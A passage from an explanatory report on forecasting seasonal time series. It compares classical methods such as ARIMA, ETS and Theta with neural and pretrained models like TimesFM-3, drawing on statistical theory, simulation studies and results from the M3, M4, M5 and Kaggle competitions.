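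The training loss affects forecasts of seasonal peaks whose dates move. Suppose a sales peak falls in one of three weeks, each with probability one third. Each week is more likely to have no peak than a peak, so the median forecast has no peak, while the mean forecast has a small one in each of the three weeks. Yu and colleagues showed the same effect on a series that jumped at random between 0 and 1. TimesFM, trained on squared error, forecast values near the mean, and Chronos-Bolt, trained on quantile loss, moved towards the median. The original Chronos, which learns a probability for each level, picked 0 or 1. On a series that alternated in a fixed pattern, all three gave similar forecasts, so the choice of loss matters much less when the season is regular.

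## What theory and simulated data show

A neural network can represent any forecast that SARIMA can make, and many that SARIMA can't, yet it often forecasts seasonal series less accurately. Statistical theory explains how this can happen, and simulations show how large the effect is, because researchers who generate the data know which model is correct.

### Why a more flexible model can forecast worse

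The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

$$E[(y-\hat y)^2]=\sigma^2+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Here σ² is the error from random noise that no model can predict. Bias and variance are defined over many alternative histories that the same process could have produced, with the model fitted to each. Bias is the gap between the average of the resulting forecasts and the best possible forecast. Variance measures how much the forecasts differ from one history to another.

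On linear seasonal data, a neural network need not have any bias. A fitted SARIMA model computes a weighted sum of past values, $w\cdot x$, and two ReLU units can reproduce any such sum over the network's input window, because

$$w\cdot x=\max(0,\,w\cdot x)-\max(0,\,-w\cdot x)$$

Estimating more coefficients adds variance to a model's forecasts. For a linear model with *k* coefficients estimated from *T* observations, estimation raises the expected squared error from σ² to about σ²(1 + *k*/*T*). With 60 observations, estimating two coefficients adds about 3%, and estimating 13 adds about 22%. The approximation breaks down as *k* gets close to *T*, and a network with thousands of weights is far beyond that point on a single series. Many settings of its weights fit the past equally well but produce different forecasts. Stopping training early reduces this problem, so the number of weights overstates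 how flexible a trained network is.

Extra flexibility improves forecasts only if it reduces error from bias by more than it increases error from variance. When a process is linear with normally distributed noise, the best forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so a correct linear model has no bias to remove. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) proves a related result for transformers that use linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the exponentials in the usual formula. On autoregressive data, linear attention is strictly worse on average than the best linear predictor, though the gap can be tiny. The proof does not cover standard attention. In the paper's experiments, linear attention matched the linear baseline but never beat it.

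Sharing coefficients across series reduces the variance of their estimates. If 1,000 shops follow the same process and each has 60 months of sales, one shared equation has 60,000 observations for its 13 coefficients, and estimating them adds only about 0.02% to the squared error. A shared equation introduces bias when the shops follow different processes, because it applies the same coefficients to all of them.

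### Can one function forecast many different series?

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that sharing one function across series is less restrictive than forecasters had assumed. They prove that for any local algorithm, which fits each series separately, some global algorithm can produce exactly the same forecasts with one shared function, however different the series are.

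A single function can reproduce every forecast that a local algorithm makes for a set of series. The proof is a lookup table that lists each series' history next to its forecast. The table would fail only if two series had identical histories but different forecasts, which can't happen because a local algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. This guarantee doesn't extend to regression on outside variables. Ice-cream sales and umbrella sales respond differently to the same temperature, so no single function of temperature can forecast both.

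The guarantee holds only if the function uses the whole history. Suppose two shops had identical sales over the last 12 months but different sales before that. Local models can give the two shops different forecasts, but a global model with a 12-month window must give them the same one. Global models therefore need a longer memory than local ones, which is consistent with the success of N-BEATS with windows of three years or more.

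A lookup table is useless for forecasting next month, when every history will be new. To compare models that have to generalise, Montero-Manso and Hyndman bound the gap between the error on past data, $E_{\text{in}}$, and the expected error on new data, $E_{\text{out}}$. For *K* series, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$E_{\text{out}}<E_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

*N* is the effective number of independent observations per series, and *C* is the number of functions, or combinations of functions, that the algorithm chooses among. A global algorithm with 1,000 candidate functions has *C* = 1,000 for any number of series. A local algorithm with the same candidates chooses separately for each of the *K* series, so *C* = 1,000^*K*.

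With 1,000 series, *N* = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.01 for the global algorithm and 0.26 for the local one, where the largest possible error is 1. The global algorithm would have to choose among 1,000^1,000 functions for its bound to be as loose as the local one's. By this measure, one network with thousands of weights can be simpler than 1,000 exponential smoothing models.

The bound assumes that the series are independent, that the error measure has a maximum, and that the number of candidate functions is finite. The last assumption is easy to satisfy because computers store numbers with limited precision. Independence is more doubtful. Shops in one country share recessions and holidays, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 unrelated series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call their comparison a heuristic because the bound describes a worst case, and a tighter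 bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The bound applies to the average over all the series. For a single series, the local algorithm has the better bound because it can fit that series at least as closely.

Their tests on real data mostly agree with the theory. On 617 monthly series from M1, an early forecasting competition, a single linear equation using 25 past values beat ARIMA, ETS and Theta models fitted to each series separately. The equation has 25 coefficients, while the ARIMA models have about 1,600 in total. Its error fell by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13, which shows that it picked up the yearly pattern without being given the period. However, the researchers plotted the test error for every window length, and a forecaster who had to choose the length in advance might have done somewhat worse.

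In these experiments, local models fitted past data better than global models but lost more accuracy on new data, as the theory predicts if they overfit. On the monthly M3 series, however, a shared linear equation was much less accurate than the local models, and a shared deep network was only about as accurate as they were.

Training one network on very different series also reduced accuracy. A deep network trained on all 100,000 M4 series together, with 12 past values as input, had a one-step MASE of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for ARIMA. Training a separate network for each frequency, such as monthly or hourly, lowered the network's MASE to 0.763, and giving a single network the frequency and other features of each series lowered it to 0.760.

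### Global models on series with a known process

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, varied the length, number and similarity of simulated series. In their seasonal process, each monthly value depends on the value from the same month a year earlier, plus noise. They fitted this process to monthly accidental deaths in the United States, generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and forecast three months ahead. The table gives the mean MASE.

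| Model | One series of 2,400 months | 100 similar series of 24 | 100 similar series of 240 | 100 different series of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, one seasonal coefficient, local | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Regression on 12 past months, local | 0.94 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Regression on 3 past months, local | 1.76 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 0.74 |
| Regression on 12 past months, shared | – | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
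| Feed-forward network, shared | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, shared | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

The 100 series of 24 months come from cutting up the single long series. On the long series, the local regression on 12 months is as accurate as the true model, because it includes that model as a special case and has enough data to estimate the other 11 coefficients as near zero. On the pieces, each local regression has only 24 observations for 12 coefficients, and its MASE rises to 1.59. The shared models learn from all the pieces together and lose little accuracy.

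When the 100 series had different coefficients, the true local model was best and the shared networks had errors 6% to 10% higher. The networks look fairly good in this setting because the coefficients were drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5, so many of the series were barely seasonal and even the three-month regression did almost as well as the rest.

Networks and other flexible models gained far more on strongly nonlinear data. On one long series from the Mackey-Glass equation, boosted decision trees had a MASE of 0.09, compared with 1.02 for linear regression. But even a model with the correct nonlinear form can be hard to estimate from short series. On a process that switches between linear regimes, such a model was best with 6,000 observations, but with 60 per series it scored 0.44, behind a shared LSTM at 0.41.

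Hewamalage and colleagues themselves chose the number of lags for the linear models and did not test ETS, so their study does not show how automatic model selection would have performed.

### A test of TimesFM-3 on nine processes

Ebrahim and colleagues compared automatic classical methods with the pretrained TimesFM-3 on series simulated from nine processes. Five of these belong to the classical families: AR(1), ARMA(1,1), ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift, SARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)12 and ETS(A,A,A) with a period of 12. A sixth is an AR(1) whose noise alternates between calm and volatile spells. The other three are the sudden jump, the curve that levels off and the intermittent demand described earlier. They generated 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), giving 36 scenarios and 7,200 series, and forecast 12 steps ahead.

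The classical methods were AutoARIMA and AutoETS, Python versions of the automatic procedures described earlier, and Theta, which amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a drift after dividing out a fixed seasonal pattern. The researchers also tested seasonal naive and the average of the three models' forecasts.

They fixed the processes, methods, measures and five hypotheses in a protocol on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before they created the first forecast file. The only evidence for that order is their own file timestamps, because they published the archive a day later. None of the five hypotheses held without qualification. For instance, the researchers expected the correct classical models to beat TimesFM-3 by the most on the shortest series, but found the reverse.

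The table gives the mean MASE for the two seasonal processes.

| Process and length | Seasonal naive | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Combination | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA, 24 | 1.03 | 4.15 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 3.08 | 1.32 |
| SARIMA, 48 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| SARIMA, 96 | 1.01 | 2.91 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| SARIMA, 200 | 1.05 | 4.16 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.70 | 1.16 |
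| ETS, 24 | 1.14 | 3.15 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 2.47 | 1.15 |
| ETS, 48 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ETS, 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ETS, 200 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With four or more yearly cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the SARIMA data and 4% to 12% lower on the ETS data. On the SARIMA data, even the seasonal naive method beat TimesFM-3 at every length. TimesFM-3 did not have the lowest error in any of the eight seasonal scenarios.

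The gap may exist because the classical methods were given the seasonal period and TimesFM-3 was not. But when the researchers gave TimesFM-3 the period as sine and cosine inputs for the month of the year, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

Theta's forecasts became less accurate on the SARIMA data as the series got longer. The seasonal pattern in that data drifts, but Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, so a longer series adds more outdated years to the estimate. Theta's errors also made the combination less accurate.

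### A correct model that cannot be estimated

On 200 series of 24 observations generated by an ETS process, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive, which estimates no parameters. The correct model was among AutoETS's candidates, but it did not select a seasonal model for any of these series. On SARIMA data of the same length, it selected one for 8.5% of the series. AutoARIMA selected no seasonal models at this length for data from either process.

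AutoETS rejects the season because AICc penalises extra parameters heavily on short series. With 24 observations, the total penalty is 90 for a seasonal ETS model without a trend and about 7 for simple exponential smoothing. To offset the difference of 83, the seasonal model must reduce the sum of squared errors by a factor of $e^{83/24}\approx 32$, which means typical errors 5.6 times smaller. In the simulated data, the noise had a standard deviation of 2 and the season moved the series by at most 5 from one month to the next, so leaving out the season only about doubles the one-step error. AICc therefore selects the non-seasonal model, whose forecasts 12 months ahead are flat or follow a straight line and miss the season.

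AutoARIMA failed less badly, probably because non-seasonal AR terms can approximate a smooth yearly wave. A pure sine wave with a 12-month period, measured from its mean, satisfies $y_t=\sqrt{3}\,y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}$. The order that AutoARIMA chose most often on the 24-month series had two AR terms and no seasonal terms.

A model is correctly specified if its equations match the true process for some values of its coefficients. It is estimable if there are enough data to find useful values. The true model in the accidental-deaths simulation was also estimable, because it had only one coefficient. Monthly ETS(A,A,A) on two years of data is correctly specified but not estimable in practice, so knowing the right family of models does not help the forecaster in that case.

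Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, calculate the fewest observations needed to fit a seasonal model. With fewer, estimates of the seasonal pattern have infinite margins of error, according to Foresight (2007), the journal that published the article. Even the minimum is not enough, and how much more data a model needs depends on how noisy the series is, so no simple rule gives a safe length.

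Hyndman's *Fitting models to short time series*, on R-bloggers, notes that a seasonal pattern usually takes *m* − 1 parameters, or 11 for monthly data, and recommends Fourier terms when *m* is large relative to the sample. The seasonal pattern in the simulated ETS data starts as a single sine wave, which one pair of Fourier terms describes with two parameters. TBATS builds its seasonal patterns from such waves, so it might have done better than AutoETS with 24 months of data, but neither simulation study included it.

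### Average accuracy and worst cases

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 scenarios. Classical methods had the lowest error in the other 20, and AutoARIMA was best in 10 of those. Four of TimesFM-3's wins are on intermittent demand and are weak evidence of its skill. About 70% of those observations are zero, and a rule that always forecasts zero had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length.

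To compare the methods' worst cases, Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error in the same scenario.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst ratio occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | SARIMA, 200 observations |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | SARIMA, 24 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | SARIMA, 24 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | SARIMA, 24 |
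| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | SARIMA, 200 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Growth that levels off, 48 |

TimesFM-3 was never far behind, which matters to a company that forecasts thousands of different series and can't check each one. Its worst result came on seasonal data with a long history, when a classical model is easiest to estimate. A forecaster with 200 months of one strongly seasonal series would have done better with AutoARIMA.

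The researchers chose this summary after seeing the results, and it depends on which methods and scenarios they included. Without the two scenarios that have only two seasonal cycles, AutoARIMA's worst ratio falls from 2.22 to 1.62, while TimesFM-3's remains 1.31. In paired tests against AutoARIMA, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in nine. In the other scenarios, the design could not reliably detect differences below about 6%.

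### Do the results survive other choices?

Part of AutoARIMA's weakness on short series comes from having to choose the orders. An ARIMA model that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, choosing the orders automatically raised the error by 10% to 14%. Nobody knows the true orders of a real series, so forecasters cannot avoid the error this way. On the 24-month SARIMA data, most fits with the true orders did not converge, and the researchers do not interpret that case.

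Software could also have caused the classical models' failures, so the researchers refitted the seasonal scenarios with the original R package. The failures on two cycles of data recurred, with ETS scoring a MASE of 3.30 on the ETS series. In one important case, SARIMA data with 96 observations, ETS scored 1.04 in R but 2.41 in Python. The Python program had estimated a seasonal smoothing weight near zero, so the 2.41 in the table reflects a software fault rather than a weakness of ETS.

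Other pretrained models had larger worst cases than TimesFM-3. The worst ratio was 2.18 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, compared with 2.22 for AutoARIMA. In the typical scenario, all of them except Chronos-Bolt were within 4% of the best method.

In another set of 7,200 series, the researchers drew the parameters at random from wide ranges. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio among the classical models was 2.12. With at least four cycles of history, AutoARIMA kept its lead on SARIMA data. Adding outliers reduced that lead to 15% and 5% at two of the three history lengths and removed it at the third, so clean simulated data probably overstate AutoARIMA's advantage.

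The researchers also ran the classical methods on the same random-parameter series without giving them the period, so the methods had to test for seasonality. AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, even though AutoARIMA's forecasts were no better. With 24 observations the test cannot run, so the program treats every series as non-seasonal. Seasonal naive then repeats the last value, and its MASE on the SARIMA data rises from 1.09 to 4.26. TimesFM-3, at 1.45, becomes the best method in the scenario, and AutoARIMA's unchanged 2.30 is compared with that instead. Much of the classical methods' apparent deficit therefore comes from comparing them with a naive rule that is given the period.

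### Longer horizons

Twelve steps is a short horizon for planning, so the researchers regenerated the nine processes and forecast 48 steps ahead. The worst ratios below exclude the curve that levels off.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

For monthly forecasts more than two years ahead, AutoARIMA had a smaller worst case than TimesFM-3, but TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario (1.06 against 1.09).

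The failure was more striking on the curve that levels off. With 200 observations, the series had flattened near 200 before the forecast began, but by the last step the average forecast had dropped to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. Repeating the last value gave a MASE of 1.11 over the 48 steps, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 8.37 for TimesFM-3. The study does not establish why all three networks forecast a decline. Anyone using them for long horizons can at least compare the forecast with the recent level of the series.

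### Prediction intervals

Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every series length. Classical intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations and 80% or more with at least 96. The difference was clear on the seasonal processes, for which the figures below are averages over all four lengths.

| Process | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | AutoETS |
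|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 85% | 76% | 66% |
| ETS | 82% | 72% | 69% |

AutoETS's intervals were too narrow even on data simulated from an ETS process, partly because standard intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. The omitted part is largest on short series.

TimesFM-3 was less reliable than its average coverage suggests, because scenarios with too much coverage offset those with too little. Its 80% intervals contained from 58% to 92% of the outcomes, depending on the scenario. On an interval score like M4's, which also accounts for width, TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA were almost equal on the SARIMA data (5.69 and 5.65, lower being better), and seasonal naive beat both with 4.58.

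After a sudden jump in the series, the classical models' intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% of the outcomes, compared with 83% to 89% for TimesFM-3's. The jump had inflated the classical models' estimates of the noise, which made their intervals about twice as wide. Coverage fell at longer horizons, from 79% in the first 12 steps to 76% in steps 25 to 48 for TimesFM-3, and from 76% to 72% for AutoARIMA.

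### What simulated data cannot show

A pretrained model cannot have trained on the values in newly generated test series, but it may have trained on series of the same type. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026), a study of synthetic training data for pretrained forecasting models, describes eleven generators, one of which produces SARIMA-like series with random coefficients and optional seasonal lags. TimesFM-3 trained partly on synthetic series, but its developers have not published exactly which ones.

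Ebrahim and colleagues looked for signs of this familiarity by comparing series of equal difficulty. TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on the three processes that no classical family describes. Familiarity could explain this, but so could AutoARIMA being the wrong model for those processes.

The simulated series also differ from real ones. The researchers summarised each series by four features, including trend strength and seasonal strength, and checked how many of 1,000 monthly M4 series had a close simulated counterpart. The fixed design covered 49% of them and the random-parameter design 76%. Even the ten most similar simulated series were poor predictors of whether TimesFM-3 or AutoARIMA would do better on a given M4 series, and by how much. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06. The two methods were about equally accurate on those M4 series,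 so AutoARIMA's lead of more than 20% on simulated SARIMA data may be specific to clean data with a strong, drifting season.

Only two of the nine processes were seasonal, and both had an additive pattern with a period of 12. The study therefore provides no evidence on hourly or weekly data, overlapping seasons or moving holidays, the cases that TBATS and large networks with long inputs were built to handle.

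## What forecasting competitions found

Real sales and electricity demand do not follow a known equation, so researchers also need to compare models on real series. In forecasting competitions, the organisers publish the earlier values of each series, hold back the later ones, and score the forecasts after entries close.

A competition result is stronger evidence than a comparison in a paper because no entrant can adjust a model after seeing the test values. Each method in a competition also has a supporter who wants it to do well, whereas a researcher who proposes a new network has little reason to spend weeks on the ARIMA model it has to beat. In M5, a 2020 contest to forecast Walmart's sales, teams could submit many sets of forecasts but had to pick one before they knew the outcomes. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 7.5% of teams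 beat the best benchmark with the set they picked, and that 12.2% would have done so if each team had picked its best set in hindsight.

M5 ended in June 2020, before any of the pretrained models described earlier existed, so its neural entries were networks that entrants trained themselves. M6, a year-long contest that began in 2022, used the prices of 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which have little seasonality.

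### M3, NN3 and CIF 2016

M3, whose results came out in 2000, had 3,003 series, of which 1,428 were monthly and 756 quarterly. The organisers compared 24 methods, and Theta had the lowest sMAPE. Theta extends only half of a series' estimated trend into the future, and Castle and colleagues think this explains much of its success. They built a simpler version that keeps the halved trend, a single moving-average term and a rule for taking logarithms. On the monthly M3 series, its sMAPE was 13.75%, against 13.91% for Theta. Only one neural network researcher entered M3, and the entry did poorly, but one entry is too little evidence to judge the networks of the time.

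NN3 was held a few years later to attract the researchers who had stayed away. It used 111 monthly series from the same sources as M3 and asked for 18 months of forecasts. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reprints the scores. A new statistical method came first with an sMAPE of 14.84%, and Theta scored 14.89%. The best neural entry, at 15.18%, was an echo state network, a recurrent network that keeps random internal weights and trains only its output layer. It ranked first on the short seasonal series, which were the hardest group. Because it had so few weights to estimate, it had less variance than an ordinary recurrent network, which may explain its accuracy on short series.

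A neural method first won one of these contests at CIF 2016, which had 72 monthly series, 48 of them artificial and 24 from banks. Slawek Smyl, who later won M4, entered a mixture of LSTMs and ETS and removed seasonality from the data before training the networks. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* reports an sMAPE of 10.83% for the mixture and 11.87% for ETS alone. With so few series, a handful could account for the gap.

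### M4: a hybrid first, combinations close behind

M4 was more than 30 times the size of M3, with 48,000 monthly series, 24,000 quarterly, 23,000 yearly, 4,227 daily, 414 hourly and 359 weekly. The series had no names or dates, and entrants received no outside variables, so M4 is the largest of these contests to test only univariate forecasting. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series.

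ES-RNN, Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a shared LSTM, won the M4 competition. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that ES-RNN's sMAPE was close to 10% lower than that of Comb, their main benchmark. Comb seasonally adjusts each series and averages three exponential smoothing forecasts, with no trend, a linear trend and a damped trend. In M3, the best method had beaten the same benchmark by only 4%.

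The table gives the OWA scores, where 1 matches the simple Naive2 benchmark and lower is better. Most come from the organisers' full report, *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Card is the entry by Castle and colleagues.

| Method | Monthly | Quarterly | Hourly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN (1st) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA (2nd) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.838 |
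| Card | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.865 |
| Theta | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.897 |
| Comb | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 0.898 |
| ARIMA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.903 |
| ETS | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.908 |
| Best pure machine learning entry | 0.94 | 0.94 | – | 0.915 |

On monthly data, which made up nearly half the series in the contest, ES-RNN's error score was about 7% lower than automatic ARIMA's. On quarterly data it tied with FFORMA, which averages forecasts from mostly classical models.

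The hourly column has by far the widest spread. Comb was much worse than Naive2, although both use the same seasonal adjustment. The likely cause is Comb's straight trend, which extends the latest slope for 48 hours. ARIMA did well while modelling only the daily period of 24 hours. The two best methods in this column, Card and ES-RNN, also modelled the weekly period of 168 hours.

Card beat ES-RNN on hourly data without a neural network. It makes two simple forecasts, one from damped average growth and one from an autoregression. It then fits a richer seasonal model to the observations and forecasts together, and uses the fitted values as its new forecasts. Castle and colleagues call this step calibration and found it especially effective for the complex seasons of weekly and hourly data. The hourly evidence is limited, however, to 414 series of 700 to 960 hours each, or about four to six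 weekly cycles. Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, later got competitive hourly results from simple machine learning methods, but they already knew the outcomes.

None of the six pure machine learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. The organisers also ran two small neural networks as benchmarks, fitting them to each series separately. The feed-forward network scored 1.64 and the recurrent one 1.48, which fits the theory that flexible models have too much variance when fitted to one short series. ES-RNN avoided this problem by sharing its network across series.

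ES-RNN and FFORMA also had 95% prediction intervals that contained close to 95% of the outcomes. This was unusual because standard intervals from classical models tend to be too narrow.

### FFORMA: learning which models to trust

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) came second. It forecasts each series with a pool of ready-made models, including ARIMA, ETS, TBATS, Theta, the seasonal naive rule and one small neural network, then averages their forecasts with weights that depend on the series. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes a training phase and a forecasting phase.

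1. Cut the last stretch off each training series, as long as the forecast horizon.
2. Summarise the rest by features, such as its length and the strength of its trend and season.
3. Forecast the missing stretch with every model in the pool and record the errors.
4. Train gradient-boosted trees to turn the features into a score for each model, so that the weighted average of the models' errors is as low as possible.
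5. For a new series, compute the features, the scores and the weights, and average the forecasts.

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the seasonal strength is above 0.6, and gives every case in a final group the same answer. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. FFORMA's trees give each model a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If ARIMA and TBATS both score 1 and ETS scores 0, their weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If they forecast 100, 110 and 120 respectively, the combined forecast is about 107.

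FFORMA learns only its weights from many series. Almost every model in its pool is a classical model fitted to a single series, so its second place is largely a success for classical forecasting. No score isolates the contribution of TBATS. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) describes a later ensemble that beat FFORMA on the M4 data with automatically generated features and a more varied pool.

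### Why combinations did so well

Of the 17 most accurate methods in M4, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The sixth-place entry took the median of four forecasts, from ETS, automatic ARIMA, a version of Theta and a variant called complex exponential smoothing. Its OWA was 0.848, about 6% better than ARIMA alone. FFORMA, which used trained weights, scored about 1% better than the median, although it combined a different set of models.

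Averaging works because different models make different mistakes. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If two models' forecast errors each have a standard deviation of σ = 10 and their correlation is ρ = 0.6, averaging the forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 8.9. The gain disappears when ρ = 1, so averaging very similar models helps little. A bad model can also make the average worse, as the straight trend in Comb probably did on hourly data. Taking the median instead limits this damage.

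Averaging forecasts also reduced the error when Hyndman ran his own software on the M3 series after that contest. Automatic ETS had an sMAPE of 13.07% and automatic ARIMA 13.57%, while the average of their forecasts scored 12.77%.

### M5: daily sales, prices and events

M5 used very different data from M4. Walmart supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten US stores over more than five years, along with prices, holidays, other events and the days of the month when some states pay food benefits. Adding up sales by product, department, store and state gives 42,840 series at 12 levels, from one product in one store up to total sales. Teams had to forecast the next 28 days of sales.

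The organisers scored squared errors, because many products sell nothing on most days and a measure based on absolute errors would have favoured forecasts near zero. For a series with *n* past observations, the score is

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac1{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

The final score was a weighted average that gave each of the 12 aggregation levels equal weight and, within each level, gave more weight to series with higher dollar sales. The single series for total sales therefore had as much influence as all 30,490 product-store series combined.

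YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, won with gradient-boosted trees. Im used the LightGBM program to train 220 models, each for a single store or for one category or department within a store, and averaged six of them for each series. The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions and calendar information. The second-placed team also used boosted trees, but with only calendar and price inputs, and adjusted the level of the resulting forecasts using N-BEATS forecasts of the more aggregated series. The third-placed entry averaged 43 networks built from LSTM layers and trained in much the same way as DeepAR.

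The best benchmark was automatic exponential smoothing. It used no prices or events, forecast each product in each store separately, and summed those forecasts to produce the higher-level ones. Of the 5,507 teams, 92.5% failed to beat it, and about 64% failed to beat the seasonal naive forecast. The winner's overall error was 22.4% below the benchmark's, but the gain varied by level.

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner (trees) | Third place (LSTM) |
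|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Store | 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For single products, where noise hides the weekly pattern, the top 50 teams improved on exponential smoothing by only about 3% on average. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the winner beat the benchmark on 58.5% of the series, and that exponential smoothing beat all of the top five on 19.3%. A 3% gain may not change what a store orders, because stores often have to order in packs. Of the 929 products Kolassa examined at a European retailer, only 18% can be ordered singly, and the most common pack holds 12.

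The winner had several advantages over exponential smoothing, including more information. When the organisers added promotions and events to an exponential smoothing method, its error fell by 5.7%. The same addition reduced ARIMA's error by 13%. Both gains were smaller than the winner's, so Makridakis and colleagues attribute the rest of its lead to learning across series and to nonlinear effects. They also compared seasonal exponential smoothing with methods for irregular demand that ignore the season, and concluded that modelling seasonality mattered more than the external variables. Even the top 50 teams had larger errors at weekends at many levels of aggregation, which suggests that they had not captured the whole weekly pattern.

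### Kaggle contests on shops, restaurants and web pages

Before hosting M5, the website Kaggle had run several forecasting contests for companies. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviews six of them, held between 2014 and 2018. In one, entrants estimated Walmart's sales on the days around storms but were given the sales from after those days, so they were filling gaps rather than forecasting.

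Classical methods won the oldest of the other five, a 2014 contest to forecast weekly sales by department in Walmart stores. For each department, the winner kept only the main patterns that the stores shared, treating the rest as noise. The winner then averaged forecasts of the cleaned series from exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simple seasonal rules. One of these models, seasonal adjustment followed by exponential smoothing, would have won by itself. All of the top eight shifted past data so that moving holidays fell in the same week every year, which let an ordinary yearly seasonal pattern include them. The third-placed entry was only 4% worse than the winner. It averaged the two closest weeks from the previous year and adjusted the result for growth and warm days.

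A year later, trees won a contest on daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain. Information about holidays and promotions was essential. The winner's inputs included the number of days since and until each event, and moving averages of sales for each weekday. Because trees can't extend a trend beyond the values in their training data, the winner corrected for the trend with a linear regression. The best entry built around classical models fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to each store and used trees to predict their errors. It finished 26th, and the winner beat it by 11%.

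The clearest neural victory came in the 2017 contest on Wikipedia page views, where a recurrent network won and networks took six of the top eight places. Entries closed before the days to be forecast, which gave better protection against leaked answers than M4 had. To help the network with the yearly pattern, the winner supplied page views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier, and a measure of how closely each page's views matched those of 365 days before. An entry that used medians of recent views and a Kalman filter, an algorithm for updating models with hidden states such as ETS, came eighth, about 6% behind the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard found that repeating the last value was a better benchmark than repeating the value from a week earlier, so the weekly pattern must have been weak on many pages. The contest therefore shows less about seasonality than its size suggests.

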